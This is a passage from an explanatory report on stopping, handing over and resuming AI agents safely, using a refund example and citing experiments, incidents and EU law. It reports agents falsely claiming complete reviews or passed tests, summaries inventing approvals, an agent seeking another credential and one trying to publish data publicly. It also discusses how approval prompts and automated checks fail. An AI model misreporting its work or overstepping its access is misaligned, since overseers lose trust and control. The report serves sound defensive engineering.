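| **Why it stopped** | The last heartbeat arrived at 10:42. The supervisor ended the run at 10:52. The cause is unknown. |
| **What it tried** | One refund request. The log contains no retry and no lookup. |
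| **Recommendation** | 1. Hold the email and revoke the token. 2. Look up the refund with the provider, and do not create a new one. If it is missing, wait and look again. If it is still missing, ask the payments team before resending the saved request. 3. Issue the $480 invoice, note the refund's status and release the lock. |
| **Confidence** | High for these steps, which a developer wrote and tested for refunds with an unknown outcome. There is no basis for guessing whether this refund went through. |

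The person should accept the task by entering the first deadline and the refund's status, much as the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. If nobody accepts it within a set time, the supervisor should alert someone else.

### Can the agent write it?

Experiments give good reasons not to rely on an agent's own account of its work, even if the agent still functions well enough when it stops to write the whole report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran the test of skipped files that Wang and colleagues cite. The researchers asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of documents or code, all short enough for the models to read in full. They counted a file as covered if even one line found only in that file had reached the model.

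Even by this generous standard, most reviews were incomplete. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the incomplete ones and left the gap unmentioned in another 213. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete reviews had one of these two kinds of misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. A person who inherited such a review would have no reason to check the files the agent had skipped.

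The coverage figures come from records of tool calls, but another language model judged whether each report was misleading. File review may also encourage this kind of claim more than payments do, since skipping a file produces no error message.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) draws on 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for real work. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is ordinary summarising, because a typical session had 59 actions and nobody needs to read about every opened file. But some claims in the reports had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had not run any, and another reported sending its changes to a shared repository when it had not.

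The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The measure was coarse, because it compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But a similar tendency would be harmful in the refund example, where the agent planned to issue a new invoice but never did.

An agent's account can also change what its successor treats as permitted. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied the summaries that agents write for themselves when their history grows too long for the model. One summary recorded a colleague's approval for renaming something but left out that he had withdrawn it. The successor carried out the renaming in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the approval with neutral text.

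False approvals were rare in the main test on new tasks, appearing in 0.1% of summaries for one model and 1.3% for the other. Both were small, openly available models, so stronger models may behave differently. Across two sets of replays, replacing false approvals reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, but in a later set the number fell only from 17 to 11 of 48. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, adding the correct permissions only partly overcame it. A harness should therefore remove an agent's statements about its own authority from the report, rather than just print the correct permissions beside them.

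### What the log can and cannot supply

The harness can fill in most of the report without using the model. It can copy the goal and authority from the assignment, and take the effects, unknown outcomes and live items from its log. It can get the deadlines from expiry times in the log and from rules a developer has stored for each platform. The model is useful mainly for explaining why it chose a step and for recommending what to do in a situation no developer foresaw. The report should label these parts as the agent's opinion. It should also identify any text the harness produced, since some harnesses issue a "final answer" that no agent wrote.

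A log records only the requests the harness sent and the answers it received, which do not always match what happened outside the harness. It may miss a program that the agent started by another route. A complete log is also too long to read in a hurry, so the harness has to select what matters, and a developer can get that selection wrong. If the log includes identifiers, the person can at least check each entry with the service concerned.

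The person taking over should be told whether an action can be undone, and that information should come from the platform because the agent may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his deleted database could not be rolled back. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit's current *Data recovery* page, customers can restore a production database to an earlier point in time, with seven days of history on one of its plans. A report should link to such a page or, better, include the result of a query to the platform.

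An agent that has crashed can't write anything, so the harness has to keep the record while the task is running:

1. When the task starts, the harness saves the assignment.
2. Before each tool call, it saves the exact request and marks it "sent". The model can add a sentence about why it wants to make the call.
3. When an answer arrives, the harness adds it to the entry.
4. Whenever the agent obtains a lock or token, or schedules a job or message, the harness adds it to a list of live items with its expiry time. It removes the item only when the service confirms that it is gone.

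If the agent crashes, the supervisor can compile the report from this record and list the outcome of every unanswered request as unknown. The record has to be on a different machine from the agent, or the same failure may destroy both. Reasons saved before each step are also better evidence than a later explanation such as the PocketOS "confession".

### How well do successors use a report?

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent during 75 programming tasks and had other agents finish the work. Every successor received the same half-changed files. Some received nothing else, while others also received the first agent's full log, a prose summary, or notes with fixed headings such as changed files, test results and uncertainties.

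| What the successor received besides the files | Tasks solved by Qwen | Median steps | Tasks solved by Devstral | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 99 | 34% | 175 |
| Full log | 53% | 41 | 49% | 73 |
| Prose summary | 51% | 53 | 44% | 123 |
| Notes with fixed headings | 51% | 55 | 45% | 125 |

All three kinds of information saved a lot of work, and a third successor, Gemma, also needed fewer steps. The gains in solved tasks were less certain, because for Qwen and Gemma the improvement from either kind of notes could be due to chance. Without notes, the successors needed the most steps when the first agent had already failed a test and started a repair. This supports telling the successor what the first agent tried.

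The fixed headings were no better than prose in this experiment, but *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for structured accounts. Across 739 invented office and coding tasks, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52% when it received a structured account of the facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work, and in 43% when it received a prose summary of about the same length. Some of the prose summaries had been cut short to fit, but the structured version also had a higher average score in a group of tasks with complete summaries.

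A full history raised the figure to 58%. When the researchers supplied the correct state of the task, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 85% of cases. The correct state included some of the answers the researchers were looking for, so this is not a fair comparison with an ordinary report. Still, it suggests that a successor can have the whole record and misunderstand where the task stands. A handoff report should therefore include the words "outcome unknown" rather than leave the reader to infer this from an unanswered request.

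A successor may repeat a completed action even when the entry clearly records it as done. Li and colleagues examined six models on 19 tasks in which the successor could see that an address update was already complete. The models repeated the update in two of 114 attempts. That rate is low, but a repeated refund would do far more harm than a repeated address change.

The successors in both experiments were agents, so the results may not apply to people. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found it cumbersome to check an agent's work from a basic list of its actions. A display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A tidy report could have the same effect, so the person taking over the refund should check the refund's status with the payment provider before acting on the report.

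## How can a stopped agent resume without repeating its actions?

A stopped agent can resume safely only if its harness can determine which of its earlier actions took effect. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which contain the agent's conversation and its place in the task. After a crash or a pause for approval, the harness loads the latest checkpoint and the agent continues from there. A user can also return to an earlier checkpoint to try something else. Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's memory but doesn't undo the effects of actions it took after that checkpoint was saved.

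### How one crash leads to two payments

Suppose the harness in the refund example saves a checkpoint after each completed step:

| Time | Event | Refund status in the latest checkpoint | Refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | The harness saves a checkpoint | Not requested | $0 |
| 10:41 | The agent requests the refund and the provider makes it | Not requested | $480 |
| 10:42 | The harness crashes before saving again | Not requested | $480 |
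| 10:52 | The supervisor restores the 10:40 checkpoint | Not requested | $480 |
| 10:53 | The agent requests the refund again | Not requested | $960 |

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of crash by killing a program after it caused an effect but before the framework saved the result. In every repetition of the test, the effect happened again when the program resumed.

More frequent checkpoints shorten the interval in which a crash could lead to a duplicate refund, but they can't remove it, because the payment and the checkpoint are in separate systems. Saving the checkpoint first doesn't solve the problem either. If the harness recorded the refund as done and then crashed before requesting it, the customer would never get the money. An idempotency key makes it safe to retry the request, but only if the restored agent sends the same key again.

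### Replaying a result or starting a new branch

A restored language model may send a different key because it writes its request from scratch. According to *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), this can happen even with the model's randomness set to zero, because rounding differences in the processors can change its output.

In one example, an agent creates a unique reference and transfers $500. A malformed reply from a receipt service then crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent creates a new reference, and the bank accepts a second $500 transfer as a separate payment.

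Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. All 10 restored runs produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The test used one small set-up, and its design made duplicates very likely because a restored agent would almost never create the same random reference twice. They also collected user reports of such problems from 12 agent frameworks and tools, including emails that CrewAI sent twice and repeated charges in the workflow tool n8n.

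The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and timestamps, and check those that show intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

If the new call had the same intent as the earlier one, ACRFence would *replay* the recorded response, returning it without contacting the bank. If the intent differed, it would block the call, show the earlier record and require an explicit *fork*, a new branch of the task. A user who rewinds to pay a different supplier would therefore have to mark the change as a new course of action.

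Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could make mistakes. For example, a customer may be owed two refunds of $480, and the second would look like a repeat. Replay also needs a recorded response, so if the agent crashed before the bank answered, someone still has to look up the transfer.

### What a framework should guarantee

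Khan proposes a contract for checkpointing, interrupting and resuming, with six requirements:

- **Continuation.** The run continues from the last saved state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the log.
- **No repeated effects.** Each effect happens at most once on a branch.
- **Faithful forks.** If a person returns to an approval and gives a different answer on a new branch, that branch follows the new answer.
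- **Valid checkpoints.** The framework rejects a corrupt state instead of saving it.
- **Single use.** Only one resume can use an approval, and an accidental repeat has no effect.
- **Consistent recovery.** Two recoveries from the same log make the same decisions about what to skip and what to run.

The framework must also let callers mark a request as a fork. Otherwise, an accidental repeat and a deliberate new branch can arrive as identical messages, and Khan proves that no framework could then handle both correctly. He adds that a run must eventually be able to finish, because a framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six requirements.

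He tested five frameworks, mostly without a language model, by crashing and resuming small programs and counting their effects:

| Framework | What happened on resuming |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | No repeats after an approval pause, but completed steps ran again after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No repeats with one way of waiting for a person; with another, earlier steps ran again, as its documentation warns |
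| CrewAI | Completed steps ran again, although the documentation for its checkpoints promises that they won't |
| pydantic-graph | A run that crashed in the middle of a step could not resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat | No repeats when Khan restored the same state twice; he tested only three of the six requirements |

The CrewAI result would be hard to notice in practice. The framework's counter ended at the correct value, but Khan's separate record showed that a completed step had run twice. If that step had charged a card, the second charge would have appeared only in the card company's records.

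LangGraph also mishandled approvals. When a person returned to an approval and changed yes to no, the framework still applied the original yes in all 80 runs with two Claude models. When several processes delivered the same approval at once, each could carry out the approved action. In one test, 16 processes carried it out 16 times in each of ten repetitions. This could happen by accident if two servers tried to resume the same agent after an outage. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. With the repair, two processes carried out the action only once in every run.

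Khan wrote the contract himself and triggered the failures deliberately, so his results don't show how often such failures occur. The results also apply to particular framework versions from July 2026. But he counted repeated work as a violation only where it contradicted the framework's own documentation, which makes the comparison fairer.

### Durable execution

*Durable execution* relies on a log of completed steps. After a crash, the system runs the program again from the beginning, but for each completed step it returns the logged result instead of repeating the work. The first step with no logged result runs normally.

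Khan tested one such system, DBOS, by killing a program while it waited for a person's decision. A new process recovered the program without repeating the effect from before the crash. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an approval, though this hardly matters if the person takes several minutes to decide.

Replay requires the program to follow the same path each time, and a program that relies on a language model may not. Suppose an agent refunds a customer's card, but on replay the model's output is to credit the account instead. The program no longer reaches the step that logged the refund, so the customer may receive both. Developers can avoid this by treating each model call as a step and logging its output for replay to reuse.

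An agent can still repeat an action if it stops after acting but before logging the action. Khan notes that Temporal may run an unconfirmed step more than once and relies on the developer to supply an idempotency key. If the model's choice caused the failure, replaying the log also repeats that choice and leads back to the failure.

### A lost connection and a lost memory

The harness keeps its record of what it requested if only the connection fails, but it may lose that record if its process crashes. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested these failures separately with three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only what the interface between agent and tool offered.

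Agents recovered from a lost connection if they had a stable identifier that let them check on the original call and continue it. They recovered from lost process state if a copy survived outside the process. Removing the relevant remedy lowered the recovery rate by 100 percentage points in each test, across 72 matched pairs of runs. Because Wang designed each failure so that its remedy would matter, these figures don't predict recovery rates in ordinary use. They do show that a stronger model could not make up for a missing identifier or copy of the state.

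### Four checks before restarting

Before an agent acts again, its supervisor should confirm four things:

1. **The cause is gone.** If the receipt service still sends malformed replies, the restored agent will crash again, and each cycle may add another payment. As with a car leaving a minimal risk condition, the evidence should not come only from the system that failed.
2. **Approvals and credentials are still valid.** A checkpoint may contain an approval that the agent has already used or a manager has since withdrawn. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot of Vault, a program for storing secrets. The supervisor should therefore check with whoever issued the approval.
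3. **The agent has read the outside world afresh.** A colleague may have issued the correct invoice by hand while the agent was stopped.
4. **Unknown outcomes are settled.** The supervisor looks up every request that received no answer, and passes any that it can't resolve to a person.

Wang's other tests support the last three checks. Stronger interface safeguards, such as refusing to overwrite a changed record, reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points when data or permissions changed before an action. When an action took effect but the reply was lost, protection against repeats reduced duplicates by 57 points. Checking the actual result reduced false final reports by 28 points on average, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously. Most of these tests used simulated services.

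### Inheriting an unsafe course of action

An agent can pass all four checks and still resume a bad plan. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models the history of a task that had already gone wrong and told them only to "Continue". The 20 simulated scenarios included refunds, medical privacy and software releases. A Qwen model modified to refuse less had written the histories. Each history began with a harmful request and ended with a harmful tool call that had been prepared but not run.

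The researchers compared this with giving the same model a legitimate task or making the harmful request directly. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action:

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

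Each figure comes from one run of each scenario, so Qwen's five-point increase is a net difference of one scenario. The increases for the other three models are much larger. A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will abandon the same work when that work appears to have already started.

Whether the agent does harm seems to depend heavily on the waiting tool call. In an exploratory test, Wu and colleagues gave two of the models shortened histories. The smaller GLM model did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the history was cut at a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it was cut elsewhere. DeepSeek did no harm with any shortened history, but it never completed the task safely either.

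The histories were artificial and contained an openly harmful request, unlike the histories of most agents that simply make a mistake. The results still support the researchers' advice to authorise actions again when work resumes. A harness can follow that advice by checking whether each call in a checkpoint may already have been sent. If so, the harness should look up the call's outcome. If the call definitely has not been sent, the harness should discard it and make the agent justify a new one against the original assignment.

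### Resume or start afresh?

The experiments with interrupted coding tasks and AgentRewind showed that resuming saves work, but those agents worked mainly on files, where repeating a step usually does little harm.

Starting a new agent discards the old agent's mistaken beliefs and plans, but it doesn't prevent repeated effects. A new agent told only to correct a double charge will probably request the refund again, because it has no record of the first request. It needs the harness's log of completed and unknown effects as much as a restored agent does.

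Whether to resume the stopped agent or start a new one depends mostly on why it stopped. If a server lost power and the log is complete, resuming makes sense because nothing casts doubt on the agent's reasoning. If the agent's own decisions may have caused the stop, it is safer to give a new agent the original assignment and a handoff report compiled from the log, but not the old plan or any pending tool calls.

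The amount of work that resuming would save also matters. Suppose resuming would save $18 in model costs, but a faulty history might lead to a second $480 refund. Resuming is worthwhile only if it adds less than 3.75 percentage points to the risk of that refund. In the refund example, a fresh start is the better choice because the agent had completed only one step and requested another, and nobody knows why it crashed.

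## Who must bring the agent to a safe stop?

A carmaker decides in advance whether the user performs the fallback, as at level 3, or the system must stop by itself, as at level 4. Software agents have no equivalent levels. The model, the harness, the platforms and the user can each handle part of the stop, and any of them may be unavailable when the agent fails. It is probably most reliable for the harness to carry out the stop, the platforms to limit the damage if the harness can't, and a person to deal with the unfinished task afterwards.

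### What each party can do

| Party | Information it has | What it can do | When it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The goal, and whatever the harness puts in its input | Interpret an unexpected situation and propose a next step | Its provider is down, or its own reasoning has failed |
| Harness | The tool calls it has sent and the answers it has received | End the run, hold messages, look up requests, release locks | It has crashed, lost its log or lost its access |
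| Platform | Requests and data on its own service | Reject tokens, enforce limits, restore data | Its own service is down |
| User | The purpose of the task and the circumstances around it | Decide whether to finish, reverse or explain the work | Asleep, busy or without the necessary access |

A model that has misread its situation is poorly suited to manage its own stop, because it will probably base the stop on the same misreading. The harness doesn't have this problem, but it may lack the information to tell a harmless action from a harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A harness that recorded both actions only as "upload"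 would have had no basis for blocking the second.

A platform has even less context. Railway could restore the PocketOS database, but the deletion request came with a valid token and nothing marked it as a mistake. The user has the context, but she can help only if someone can reach her.

### Who should respond to which failure

The allocation below is a proposal and does not come from any law or standard. It covers the immediate job of containing the failure.

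| Failure | First responder | Second responder |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Harness | User |
| Model provider's outage | Harness | User |
| Harness crash | Supervisor on another machine | Platform |
| Expired credential | Harness | User |
| User absent | Harness | Another named person |
| Platform fault | Harness | Platform's operator |

**Model error.** The harness comes first because it can block the next tool call without relying on the model's judgement. It will still miss many errors that produce a wrong answer rather than an obvious breakdown. The user comes second because recognising a wrong refund may require knowing the customer. Until then, a hard limit at the payment company caps the loss.

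During a model provider's outage, the harness can't get instructions from the model, so it needs a stop routine written in ordinary code. For the refund, the routine would hold the email, look up the payment and release the lock. If the lookup gives no clear result, the user decides what to do. The harness could switch to another model, but that model would first have to determine the state of the half-finished task.

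If the harness crashes, the supervisor can revoke the agent's token and compile a handoff report, provided that the supervisor and the log survive. If the same failure disables the supervisor, only the platform can act, and only through arrangements made beforehand, such as short-lived tokens and locks that expire. The company has to choose those expiry times carefully, because some tasks are safer with the lock in place.

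When a credential expires, the model may look for another one, as the PocketOS agent did, and the harness should prevent this. But the harness may also have lost the access it needs to release the agent's locks. A platform could solve this with a second credential that outlasts the first and permits only lookups and the release of the agent's own locks. Otherwise the user has to renew the access, because an agent should not extend its own authority.

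If the agent asks the user for approval and gets no answer, the harness should apply the default that a developer chose for that kind of task, then alert another named person. It should not treat silence as consent or wait past a deadline if missing it would cause harm. A shared queue is a weaker backup than a named person, as Waymo's backlog showed.

If a platform fails, for example when a payment company goes down in the middle of a refund, the harness is responsible first. It can stop sending requests, record the refund's outcome as unknown and schedule another check. The platform's operator comes second because only it can repair the service and establish which requests took effect. The user can still tell the customer about the delay.

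The table does not include the model, even though it is the only party that both has access to the goal and can respond within seconds. No written routine will fit every situation, so a working model should be free to propose a better stop, which the harness can carry out if the rules permit it. But the company can't rely on the model to make a proposal, or on the proposal being right.

The user never has to respond first either. An agent built this way would resemble a level 4 system because it stops without help and someone recovers it later. If the user had to act first in even one foreseeable case, the agent would be closer to level 3, since SAE does not allow a partial level 4.

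### Is the user a credible fallback?

Many companies will name the user as the fallback anyway, because it costs less than building a stop routine. Judging by the level 3 role, this is credible only if the user gets an alert, can act on it, and has enough time to do so. In the refund example, the agent stops at 10:42 and the misleading email is scheduled to go out at 16:00. A billing clerk who reads the alert at 11:00 and can open the mail scheduler meets all three conditions. If she is in meetings until 17:00 or has no access to the scheduler, she is not a fallback for that email, even if the company's policy names her as one.

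**The alert** is necessary because people rarely watch a long run. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 regular AI users interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while the coding agent Codex worked. Eight participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted to leave an agent running while they did something else. Four participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) described running several coding agents at once.

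Developers often choose to limit how closely they oversee agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They also did some of their supervision before the run, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent.

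An alert has to make the failure obvious. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily spotted it when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks, even when they felt confident.

**The ability to act** depends partly on what the alert contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" does not show what the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products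 show only a raw command on one line.

People also stop reading prompts. Anthropic reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor running the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

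Human review would have added almost nothing to that check. The check let 116 commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the others, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer with a live customer database has more to lose and may read more carefully. In everyday use, however, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. But participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, so repeated approval may reflect fatigue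 rather than trust.

More prompts can therefore make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who has already approved 300 routine actions is more likely to approve a malicious one than a reviewer who receives five requests. A request to take over should also look different from an ordinary prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is some reason to present a takeover request as a short plan with deadlines, although plans may simply give people more to disagree with.

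Even attentive users may not be able to fix what goes wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people working with an agent on three tasks reached a wrong result in 16 of the 31 completed attempts.

**Enough time** means that the user can take over before the grace period ends. A company can run unannounced drills to measure how long users need to take over. If the slowest responses take three hours and the lock on a customer's record does serious harm after one hour, the harness has to release the lock itself.

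### What the EU AI Act requires

EU law requires a safe stop, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, requires that people overseeing such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

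The Act does not explain what a safe state is, and none of the 68 definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, from the Act's original text, covers the term. A company could therefore argue that whatever state its system halts in is safe, which is the same gap that Smith found in the minimal risk condition. A stricter reading is more plausible, because the words "in a safe state" must add something to "halt". Under that reading, a button that ends the agent's loop but leaves a live token and an unanswered payment request should not be enough.

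Technical standards may eventually settle the question. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which was still a confidential working document in early 2026.

Companies have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the obligations apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

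The Act divides the work between two parties. The *provider* develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system; a person using an agent privately is not a deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

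The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 26 has no rule about tasks that a suspended agent leaves unfinished.

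These duties resemble the three conditions for a credible fallback, except that Article 26 sets no response time. Companies may also document the duties without fulfilling them in practice. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person responsible would see an alert at the weekend.

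One company may have both sets of duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, described in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company that creates an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, becomes a provider. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person is kept in the loop.

The refund agent would probably fall outside Article 14. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and data protection rules as applying to customer service agents that process refunds, and treat these agents as high-risk only if they contribute to decisions on matters such as credit or insurance. Many agents that move money or delete files may therefore have no duty under the Act to halt in a safe state. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act has no separate category for agents and describes the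 Commission's thinking on them as "only preliminary".

### Official guidance and product rules

Singapore has gone further in writing guidance specifically for agents, though it is not law. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, dates the launch to 22 January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's powers in advance and to define checkpoints that need human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) adds that users should have a contact point in case the agent malfunctions, which is useful for the second responder. However, the approval experiments suggest that a checkpoint works only if prompts are rare and informative.

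The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST set out plans in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* for voluntary standards, open protocols and research on agent identity. The initiative contains no rule on how an agent should stop. The law firm Pillsbury describes a related concept paper on identity and authorisation. The work on identity could still help, because a platform can revoke one agent's access only if it can distinguish that agent from the company's other software.

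Nannini and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that an organisation deploying an autonomous agent remains fully accountable for the agent's security and data protection risks. The Spanish authority advises against letting an agent combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data and taking actions that affect people without human oversight.

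Products' built-in rules also determine who must step in. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated check reviews tool calls in place of the user. If the check blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in a session, the product returns to asking the user for approval. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes the user the fallback in some of the hardest cases, although people were much worse than the check at spotting dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test. The advice may still be sound for someone who reviews one important change and has not just clicked through 50 prompts.

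*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that OpenAI's Codex lets users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer. Broader permission reduces fatigue, but an approval given in the afternoon may still apply at midnight, when the user is asleep and the task has changed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which likewise found that permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

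### Who should bear the cost of failure?

The duty to respond to a failure is separate from the duty to pay for it. A harness can respond, for example by holding back an email, but only a person or a company can owe compensation.

The best argument for holding the developer liable is that only the developer can build and test the stop routine, and a customer can't add a missing log after a crash. EU law is moving toward developer liability. According to Nannini and colleagues, the revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes producers strictly liable for damage caused by defective AI systems. The argument against this is that the developer doesn't choose the task or the permissions. A well-built harness can still do great harm if its owner gives it an administrator token for a job that needs only read access.

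The deployer is the company that runs the agent. It chooses the task, grants the access, decides who is on call and gains from the work. Its customers also deal with it directly, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada, and should not have to work out which supplier's software failed. Trading rules similarly make brokers control the limits on their customers' orders. But a small shop can't inspect a model or repair a cloud service, so it may pay for defects it had no means of finding. The shop could reasonably recover those costs from its suppliers, but this does little to justify making customers pursue the suppliers themselves.

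A **user** who approved an action, or switched off the prompts after a clear warning, can fairly be said to have accepted the risk if they understood the action and had a real chance to refuse it. But the experiments show that many approvals meet neither condition. Users also switch off the prompts often enough that developers should plan for it, and Article 14 already extends oversight to "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of high-risk systems.

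**Responsibility could fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.** Suppose lost replies cause one duplicate refund of $480 a year at each of 1,000 companies, or $480,000 in total. The payment provider could prevent nearly all of them by supporting idempotency keys, for $50,000 a year. Each company could also pay staff $2,000 a year to check every refund by hand, but that would cost $2 million in total. If every company bears its own loss, none will spend $2,000 to save $480, and the provider has little reason to spend anything. Making the provider pay for the duplicates would give it a reason to support the keys.

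That party is hard to identify because it changes with the type of failure, and some fixes, such as idempotency keys, need two parties. Legal disputes over who should have acted could last years. Companies can avoid some of these disputes by assigning responsibility for each type of failure in their contracts before the agent starts work, with the deployer still answerable to the customer. A small company has little power to negotiate such terms with a large cloud provider, so lawmakers or standards bodies may have to set the default.
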